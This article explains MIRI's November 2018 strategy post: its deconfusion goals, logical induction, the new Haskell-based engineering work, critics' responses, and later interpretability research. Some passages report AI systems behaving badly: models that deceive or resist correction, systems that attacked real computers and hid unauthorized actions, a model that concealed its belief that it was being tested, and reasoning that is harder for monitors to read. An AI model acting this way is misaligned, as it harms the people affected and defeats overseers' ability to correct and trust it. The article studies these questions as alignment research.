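# MIRI's 2018 strategy update, "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions"

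## What the post was and how MIRI came to write it

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* is a long blog post, published on 22 November 2018, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out its strategy. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the danger that AI systems more capable than people could pose. In the post, MIRI described a new, software-based research program and said it would keep most of its results inside the organization.

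The post has four parts, which cover the research, "deconfusion" (reaching concepts clear enough to think with), the new privacy policy and, at length, a pitch to software engineers, whom MIRI hoped to hire. It also addressed donors, since MIRI was running its yearly fundraiser until 31 December (MIRI 2018). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, is the listed author, but a footnote explains that several staff members wrote the text together. Soares endorsed the whole, supplied many of the ideas and wrote "a decent number of the words". The post's "we" therefore does not imply a single opinion. Soares mentions, for instance, that colleagues disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

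### Alignment, AGI and gradient descent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment is the problem of building an AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why they expected this to be hard in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Even without a human-like lust for power, a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to take resources that people use, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

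Makers of modern AI systems mostly do not write down how a system should do its task. They train it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model in the direction that reduces its error. Take a model with a single number, w, whose error is (w − 3)². The error is smallest at w = 3, but the procedure does not know that. It starts at w = 0, where the error is 9, and computes the slope of the error there, which is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. A negative slope means that the error falls as w rises. The procedure then subtracts the slope times a small step size, here 0.1:

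new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

The error is now 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08, and each further step covers a fifth of the distance that remains.

A large model contains billions of such numbers, and the procedure adjusts all of them by the same rule. The rule reduces the system's error on the training data but doesn't describe how the finished system does its task. Years after the post, Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers still did not understand how their models do most of what they do. MIRI took this opacity as a starting point for its 2017 and 2018 plans.

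### From building AI quickly to studying ideal agents

MIRI had changed course several times before 2017. According to the timeline MIRI now publishes, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI led to the online forum LessWrong, and the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main work.

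That research became known as agent foundations, after the agenda that Soares and Benya Fallenstein published in 2014. It studies how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and judge whether to trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the full tree of possible moves and work back through it. No machine can build that tree, but the solution shows what practical chess programs are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations of that kind for general intelligence. They granted that engineers have often built things before understanding them, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where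 mistakes kill people.

By 2018 MIRI had come to call much of this work "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Standard theories of rational choice fit Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is too small to store an accurate model of it. She can alter herself, so she has to work out whether she will still want the same things afterward. She is also made of parts, some of which may work against her.

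One of their examples, the five-and-ten problem, shows how Emmy's position causes trouble even when the right choice is obvious. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money counts. The program can read its own code and that of its small world. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

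Now consider the statement P: "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." Suppose P has a proof. A program that searches long enough will find the proof and take the 5. It then gets 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because the program does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can establish this by its own reasoning. Here a theorem of Martin Löb's from 1955 applies. Writing □P for "P is provable", it reads

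□(□P → P) → □P

or in words: if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. The proof therefore exists, the program finds it, and it takes the five dollars. More time to think does not help, since a long search is exactly what leads it to the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by tying the 5 to finding a proof and making the 10 the default. A reader may also doubt that a puzzle about proof-searching programs has much to do with systems trained by gradient descent. Soares and Fallenstein had faced the same doubt about a related problem, in which an agent must trust a successor that reasons as it does. They replied that many of the obstacles reappear in early versions of logic with probabilities. This makes it less likely that strict logic alone causes the difficulty, but leaves open whether a trained system would ever meet it. Outside funders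 also remained unsure of the value of this research.

### The change of 2017

In April 2017 MIRI told its supporters that senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had believed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives four pieces of evidence:

- AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would probably draw more talented people into it.
- Leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory FAIR had made AGI their stated goal, and researchers were more open to discussing it.
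- Groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs of being profitable.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best.

The first three bear on how much effort the world would put into AGI, and only AlphaGo bears on how difficult AGI is. MIRI's staff were impressed that existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met so few obstacles in a game that relies heavily on pattern recognition. They did not consider the program a great conceptual advance, but they concluded from it that matching people in other fields might take fewer new ideas than they had thought. This conclusion extrapolated from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner to work that has neither.

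MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, but on average they put the chance of AGI before 2035 "moderately higher" than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined view still gave a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI in 2035. MIRI published no figures, so the forecast is hard to score.

MIRI concluded that if time was short, few important new organizations would enter the field, and relations with the existing laboratories mattered more. It also concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Yet in 2017 MIRI's agenda on Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems shrank. MIRI had begun this agenda in 2016, and judging by its name, it was the part of MIRI's work closest to the systems of the time. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that the agenda's problems had proved less obviously tractable than those of its other agendas,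 and that the researchers working on them had moved on, on good terms.

MIRI put the money and staff into other work. The April update announced "very preliminary and exploratory" research in new directions, which MIRI would keep private "at least through late 2017", partly because it feared hastening AGI. It planned to review in the autumn how much effort the work deserved and whether to make any of it public. It also began to look for software engineers who could quickly build and test ideas. Soares predicted that the public, mathematical research would produce fewer new results than in 2015 and 2016. On MIRI's own scale of one to five, work on how an agent can model a world larger than itself did fall, from 5 in each of those years to 2, but work on trusting a successor scored 4, when Soares had expected a 1.

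The research team changed at the same time. According to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter*, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left, while Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff joined as full-time researchers. The first two engineers joined later that year. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at the search startup Quixey.

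MIRI could afford this because 2017 was by far its best year for donations. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) dates the gift to May. In October the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, awarded $3.75 million over three years, with $1.25 million paid immediately. MIRI took in $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 income, and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42 percent of the 2017 income came in cryptocurrency, which was booming that year.

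In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000, because it doubted MIRI's approach and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), it became more confident mainly because a machine learning researcher of high standing gave a very positive review of one result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of opinion among its advisers, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget with its 2017 grant. The review praised MIRI's older mathematical work, but because the grant was for general support, MIRI could also use it to pay engineers on the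 new work.

After receiving this money, MIRI (2017) said in its fundraising post of 1 December 2017 that it aimed to hire around ten new research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. Its central estimate was that its budget would rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Earlier plans had stopped at 13 to 17 researchers, but MIRI now expected to exceed that. In the same post, MIRI sketched how AGI could lead to a good outcome and warned donors that "experiment" means that most things tried do not work.

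### What was new in November 2018

A year later Soares sounded more confident, writing that nobody at MIRI expected the new line of research to end soon and that some hoped it would offer a way to approach all the basic problems of alignment. MIRI also kept agent foundations as a major focus.

In 2017, MIRI kept one exploratory project private and set a date to review that decision. In November 2018, it made privacy the default for most of what it discovered. The practice had been spreading for some time, and MIRI dates its start to early 2017 in its review of that year, which came out six days after the post. MIRI had also promised closer exchanges with OpenAI and DeepMind and a series of essays on strategy in its April 2017 update, but in the 2018 post it set outreach aside as an aim.

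MIRI also widened its search for staff. In the fundraising post, it had sought exceptional engineers, "particularly ones with machine learning experience". In the 2018 post, it sought strong programmers, roughly as good as Google's best, and did not require a doctorate, a machine learning background or earlier research. Soares explained that MIRI could now turn the work of good engineers into research progress, whereas before it had known only how to use a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI had prepared for growth over the summer by enlarging its operations team and giving its chief fundraiser a central part in recruiting, as MIRI (2018) reported in September. It also ran workshops for computer scientists, each lasting four and a half days, partly to find candidates.

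The research predated both announcements. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years before the post, when MIRI did not know whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. At least one of the new directions also drew heavily on ideas Soares had considered in 2015.

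## Why MIRI thought alignment needed new concepts

MIRI's 2018 plan depends on what Soares called deconfusion, which MIRI defined in the post as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares illustrated it with a child who asks how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides.

8 + ∞ = ∞

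8 = 0

The first line seems right and the second is absurd, though only ordinary school algebra separates them. The mistake is to treat infinity as a number that subtraction can cancel. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Georg Cantor replaced the vague word with a test, by which two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. For example, the list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is the same size as the list that starts at 8, because 0 pairs with 8, 1 with 9, and in general n with n + 8. The first list contains all of the second plus eight extra numbers, so in this sense 8 plus infinity is infinity.

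Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing the second list from the first leaves eight numbers, while removing the first list from itself leaves none. We therefore can't cancel infinity from both sides of an equation.

Soares pointed out that a student who learns this does not need to be as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can pass deconfusion on to others. He saw a similar change in the discussion of AI risk. In 1998, people kept returning to remarks such as "the economy's already superintelligent" or "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip those exchanges by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

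This comparison is loose, because "8 = 0" proves that something has gone wrong, whereas "we could just unplug it" is a clear claim that may be false. MIRI had no equally clear sign that its concepts were confused, or that it had resolved the confusion. Soares granted that, for the time being, people had to judge such progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

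### Logical induction

One of MIRI's own examples of deconfusion was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set out to fill a gap in probability theory, whose standard rules don't allow for uncertainty that more thinking would resolve. For example, someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. But the standard rules require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, every statement logically implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

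Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a 50 percent chance will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which settles the bets. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

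Suppose two claims about a program's output cannot both be true, and the reasoner prices each at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 in total, and owe at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new pairs of claims, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So its prices for such pairs must eventually add up to about $1 or less, even before anyone runs the programs. Similarly, if the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could sell every time, pay out about one time in ten, and gain 40 cents per sale on average. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

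Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Their algorithm wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its impracticality did not bother Soares, who cared more about the confusion it had removed than about the algorithm itself. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. The result is good evidence that MIRI could turn a vague question into an exact one, but much weaker evidence that the answer would help align an AI.

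### The argument and its first premise

Soares did not number the steps of the case for more work of this kind, but it rests on five premises:

1. People will have to aim very powerful optimization precisely.
2. Present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are too vague for that.
3. Developers can reach AGI without better concepts.
4. A system trained to achieve X may end up pursuing something else.
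5. A small group can find the missing concepts, and others can then learn them quickly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that the aim has to be very precise. He argued that even an AI with the vaguest understanding of people could tell that they would not approve of it killing its user. In his view, a system that starts out roughly right will ask the user what to do and will not manipulate anyone, and this behavior will lead to its remaining errors being corrected. He compared good behavior to a large crater that developers only have to land somewhere inside.

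Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, drew on this argument in a 2017 critique of MIRI's mathematical research. Soares answered that choices which look small early in a design can be very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. But Soares thought a serious flaw would more likely stop the AGI from working, or leave its makers aware that it was misaligned but unable to fix it in reasonable time, than end in catastrophe. On this account, imprecision first delays a careful team, and leads to disaster if that team, or a less careful one, goes ahead anyway.

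### Two meanings of optimization

Soares's evidence for the second premise was partly personal. If pressed to explain "optimization" and "aiming", Soares would have had to take care not to talk nonsense. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), John Maxwell thought MIRI was partly confusing itself by using "optimization" for two activities that had little in common. In machine learning, to optimize is to find where a mathematical function is highest or lowest, as gradient descent does when it reduces a model's error. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences.

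Separating the two meanings makes MIRI's worry easier to state but does not remove it. Training searches for numbers that reduce error, and MIRI feared that this search could produce a system that steers the world toward ends of its own. The distinction does not explain when or why this would happen.

Soares gave another example of a question that nobody could yet state properly. AlphaGo reasons about a Go board and would not try to take over the world even with an implausible amount of computing power. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. The possibilities the system considers need not literally include physical reality, because ancient people reasoned well without any idea that equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system must build a small model of the whole of reality, but that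 does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model when a chessboard does not. Soares left this open and suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes the kind of research that might help. It is set in a world with airplanes but without calculus or Newton's physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute and worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso suggests that the pilot could steer along the way. Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody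 can solve it.

Beth's cannonball stands for problems such as how an agent can trust its successors, and the missing calculus stands for problems such as logical uncertainty. The dialogue explains why a researcher might study a toy problem that no real system will face. Yudkowsky chose an example where readers already know that the missing theory exists and matters, so it cannot show that the same is true of AI. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newton's mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, because many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory.

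### The lesson of evolution

Soares cites evolution as evidence for both the third and the fourth premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding what it was doing, so a process with no understanding can reach general intelligence through successive improvements. It also selected only for the spread of genes, but the brains it produced pursue goals that merely correlated with spreading genes in the past, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that huge amounts of gradient descent would likewise yield an AGI whose internal goals differ from those its makers trained it to achieve.

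Christiano accepted that AGI might come without new ideas about intelligence. In 2016 he put the chance of such "prosaic" AGI above 10 percent and concluded that researchers should study how to align systems built with known methods. Models have since become far more capable while their makers still cannot explain most of what happens inside them, which supports the premise he shared with MIRI.

The two sides disagreed about what training does to a system's goals. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano said that people who tried could probably breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans, friendly and docile. A breeder can check for docility in every generation, whereas evolution never selected for obedience to evolution. Christiano guessed that the odds were about two to one that alignment was a real problem, and that failing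 at it would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 percent. He warned that these numbers were made up and would be different on another day.

Christiano's plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat. In an exchange in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argued that misalignment arises from specific pressures rather than by magic. Yudkowsky could not see how combining many agents of modest intelligence would produce powerful understanding unless they were in effect running an AGI whose code they did not understand.

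The breeding example weakens the claim that training must go wrong, but it assumes the breeder can tell a docile animal from one that only behaves well under observation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. These incidents bear directly on the fourth premise because they show that trained systems sometimes do what their makers tried to prevent. They do not establish that any of the systems had a lasting goal of its own, as Soares feared. They also make the Go board puzzle less pressing in practice, since these systems plainly act in the real world, whatever the right definition turns out to be.

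### Whether a small group could find the concepts

Soares supported the fifth premise with an example from the history of physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations that any physicist can learn. Soares concluded that such ideas often come from small communities and spread quickly once they are clear. Some ideas also have to come in sequence, because one confusion may hide the next, so adding people does not always speed up the work.

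These examples are successes, and there are few records of small groups whose intuitions led nowhere. Faraday could also test his ideas with a magnet and a coil of wire, whereas MIRI was trying to understand a kind of machine that did not yet exist.

Dewey agreed that basic science has an outstanding record but put the chance that MIRI's mathematical program would be very helpful at about 10 percent. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known such description, AIXI, defines an ideal agent that no computer can run, and it had inspired a few researchers but had little other use. Most AI researchers, including some who took the danger seriously, were not enthusiastic about MIRI's program. Dewey also thought it would be better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate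 or approve of. Such a system would reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He gave the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as better examples of useful theory, and said a good theory of logical uncertainty might help as Bayes's work had. These examples show that theory has sometimes been useful in AI, but not that MIRI's would be.

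Dewey still wanted someone to do the research, since few others would, and thought MIRI was about the right size for it. His critique predates the post by a year and does not cover the new software-based work. But Soares wrote that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either, and much of Dewey's doubt therefore applies to that work too.

### What success would require

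Soares wanted the first highly capable optimizers that researchers find to be ones that they know how to aim. The understanding also had to reach the developers of AGI before they built and deployed it. In its fundraising post of December 2017, MIRI (2017) had placed this goal in a longer chain, working backward from the outcome it wanted:

1. People work out what a good long-run future would be and bring it about.
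2. To do so without locking in a mistake, they need a stable period in which to learn and deliberate.
3. Before that period can begin, the acute danger of a catastrophe has to end.
4. Ending the danger takes a new technology that reduces it.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to use AGI for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the capabilities that the job demands.
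7. To build one, a trustworthy and secure project needs enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Its developers also need to know which problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
8. Developers can have this knowledge only if the field steers toward kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI's research was meant to help with the last step. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions for being trustworthy and secure. The 2018 post kept the chain's limited ambition. Soares wrote of attacking all the basic problems of alignment, but a footnote restricted this to AGI that performs limited tasks, excluding a fully autonomous AGI that people could entrust with the whole future.

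This plan is fragile because every step has to succeed. MIRI called it the most likely route to success but thought other routes deserved some effort. Christiano's picture was closer to a series of alternatives, where one could work if another failed. The problem might turn out to be easy, developers might solve it as they went along, theorists might solve it on paper first, or people might decline to build a system they knew was dangerous.

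### Whether modern systems are too opaque

The seventh step sets a demanding standard, that developers be able to account for all the computation in an AGI that contributes to its general intelligence. Soares judged in 2018 that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made major progress on its robustness. Christiano was more optimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. The eight years of research since then allow a partial test of these views.

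The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories no longer have a full account of neural networks as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey explained in December 2026 that it now favors work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gave practical reasons, such as the need to find out why models had misbehaved and to catch problems that their written output does not reveal. These reasons do not imply that a full account is impossible.

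More limited methods have had some success. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first turns the target model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it works, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

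The strongest challenge to MIRI's premise comes from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, the small units that make up the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now estimates, from Cammarata's preliminary audits, that about 90 percent of the neuron units in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the methods work on the laboratories' unpublished designs. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not by itself explain how the system makes a decision.

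Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble, but this source of insight is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Modern systems are still opaque by MIRI's standard, because nobody can account for all of their important computation. But researchers can now detect some information that a model's output leaves out, which is more than Soares's judgment would suggest. It is still unsettled whether alignment requires a full account of this computation or only good enough detection.

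Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Bensinger's page, suspected that any model able to recognize cats or judge Go positions would be very complicated, whatever its design. If so, gradient descent may not be the reason such models are hard to understand. MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, betting that a different design could at least make the complexity understandable.

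## The engineering research and how it turned out

MIRI's new research directions had the same purpose as agent foundations, deconfusion, but used a different method. Agent foundations consisted mostly of definitions and proofs. In the new work, MIRI's staff built software to test their intuitions, along with infrastructure to run these tests in quick succession. The starting ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares.

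In the MIRI post, Soares gave several reasons for optimism about the work. It seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so new staff no longer had to share their colleagues' research taste as closely. Lines of research that had looked unrelated turned out to help one another. Feedback was also clearer, because researchers could check whether a program compiled or a proof existed. Soares still guessed that most outsiders would think the work was only of academic interest. They had little to judge it by, since MIRI published three broad themes and no technical details.

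### The three themes

The first theme was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would replace gradient descent and be designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. MIRI wanted these foundations to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, and for some of the same reasons, but did not aim to match machine learning in efficiency, speed of development or ease of use.

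MIRI needed a method as general as gradient descent that produced models people could understand, which is hard to achieve. Gradient descent works on pictures, text and Go positions alike because it needs only a measure of error and a model whose numbers it can adjust. Its users don't have to know how the finished model will solve the task, which makes the method general but also leaves them with a model they do not understand. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting to solve this problem were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but thought MIRI's own had a chance. The post does not reveal what MIRI's method was or why it should avoid the usual failures.

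In a comment on Bensinger's page, Charlie Steiner questioned whether any design could avoid complexity, but thought a designer might at least hide it by building a model from reusable units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. But Steiner argued that residual networks, a very successful existing design, work well precisely because they aren't built on the assumption that each neuron is a unit a person would recognize.

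MIRI's early work could not settle this. Soares wrote that the algorithms under study would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon, so they had not yet been tried on the kind of task where Steiner expected the trouble to appear.

John Maxwell, another commenter there, gave a reason to want a second foundation even if it had its own flaws. He quoted a description of how NASA has three teams write the same software independently and then takes a vote among the three programs, since all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Different optimization methods might likewise have different weaknesses. However, a vote is useful only if each system can do the job, so Steiner's doubt still applies.

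The second theme was to work out which parts of cognition "can be very transparent as cognition". Soares ruled out achieving this by returning to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand. A rule such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" is easy to read, but somebody has to think of every rule. He also ruled out abandoning subsymbolic processing entirely. This is the kind of processing in a neural network, where no programmer assigns a meaning to any particular number.

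Soares did not define "transparent as cognition", but it plausibly means more than access to every operation. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can already read all its numbers and follow each multiplication without knowing what problem the calculations are meant to solve. MIRI presumably wanted to recognize the steps as reasoning. It has not said publicly which parts of cognition it studied or whether it found any that qualified.

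For the third theme, MIRI experimented with alignment problems "deeper than" any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment. Soares did not name these problems. The hiring pitch mentions one question the research might shed light on: whether there is a "loophole-free" way to put an upper limit on the optimization inside an optimizer. A developer might want such a limit to build a system that tries only moderately hard, but the system could get around a carelessly designed limit by, for instance, writing a second program that has none. The post does not indicate whether MIRI ever ran an experiment on this question.

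### Why MIRI used Haskell

All the new approaches used abstract theory to reason about the software that MIRI was building. For this reason MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programs consist largely of functions in the mathematical sense, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory. A type is a description of what a piece of code takes in and gives back. Here is a small illustration, which is not MIRI's code:

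```
double :: Int -> Int
double n = 2 * n
```

The first line gives the type of "double", which takes an integer and returns an integer. A function with this type cannot normally send a message, read a file or check the time, because its type would then have to be `Int -> IO Int`. Someone who reads only the first line therefore knows that the function may return the wrong number, or never finish, but will not contact another computer. In many other languages, they would have to read the whole function, and every function it calls, to be sure.

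Types can also express logical statements. *Bug-free Code*, an online introduction, describes the Curry–Howard correspondence, a discovery from 1934 that links programs to proofs. A type corresponds to a theorem, and writing an expression of that type proves the theorem. For example, a function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B is a proof that A implies B. The more detailed the type, the harder it is to find a program that fits. So the two kinds of feedback Soares advertised, whether the code passes the type checker and whether there is a proof, are closely related.

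By 2019 MIRI was also looking for people with experience of dependent types, which can refer to particular values. They let a programmer state, for example, that joining a list of length m to one of length n gives a list of length m + n. The compiler then rejects any version of the code that loses an item.

These tools offer some transparency that gradient descent does not, but they fall far short of making an AI understandable. `Int -> Int` is also the type of a function that triples its input. Similarly, a programmer could give an image classifier a type that takes a picture and returns a label. The type would guarantee that the classifier does nothing else, but it would not show how the classifier tells a cat from a dog. To go further, the programmer would need to state in a type what good reasoning is, which MIRI was confused about.

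### Whether more engineers brought more progress

MIRI believed that good engineers could now advance its research, so it recruited them. The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer who maintains a large share of the libraries around the language's core. MIRI (2018) announced his arrival six days after the strategy post, with initial funding from its longtime donor Jaan Tallinn. In the same announcement, it appealed to other functional programmers, whom it considered especially well suited to developing more transparent foundations for AI.

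Kmett's case is nevertheless a poor test of MIRI's claim. Half his job was his own project, a language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI said this project was independent of the new research directions and not part of its core research. Kmett later said he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's projects and sometimes helped when one was close to his expertise. Some of what he wanted to do needed outside feedback and was poorly suited to being done in private.

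In December 2017 MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. When MIRI (2018) opened its next fundraiser, it had hired two and still thought ten "doable (though ambitious)". In its review of 2018, MIRI counted three hires, Kmett, Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor, and thought six to eight most likely. According to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), Payor had spent three years at a software startup and held a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

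MIRI did better than that. By December 2019, it had added eight people, and a ninth was due to start in February (MIRI, 2019). That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. One of the newcomers, Jeremy Schlatter, had worked at Google and OpenAI. MIRI planned to add around ten more people by the end of 2021.

Recruiting took a lot of effort. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, and of that year's participants one joined full time and four became interns. Spending also rose faster than MIRI had forecast:

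| Year | Forecast | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | around $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | slightly above $7.4 million |

The 2018 figure includes about $300,000 for securing and fitting out a new office. In 2020 MIRI spent more than its central estimate of $6.8 million, mostly because it moved staff and took precautions during the pandemic. The three years add up to about $17 million, but this covers everything MIRI did, so it is only an upper limit on what the new research directions cost.

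The number of hires also overstates how many people worked on the new directions. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI described in December 2019 as its newest addition, came with a separate agenda on aligning systems trained by machine learning. Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to exempt this agenda from its privacy policy.

MIRI showed that it could find and pay engineers, but readers have to rely on its own yearly assessments to judge whether the engineers' work led to progress.

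### From "steady and significant" to "largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", which matched its high expectations. But the work was going much more slowly than MIRI wanted, partly because of the ordinary difficulties of developing software.

MIRI had at least given outsiders a way to check its public mathematical research. Scott Garrabrant, who led agent foundations, had forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas during 2018, on its one-to-five scale, and then graded the results. Two areas met the forecast and three fell short. Work on how an agent can model a world larger than itself, for example, scored 1 against a forecast of 3. MIRI cautioned that outsiders could learn little about its overall progress from the grades, since more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It published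 no such forecasts or grades for the new directions. It also stopped registering forecasts for its public work, because it could not predict what it would disclose.

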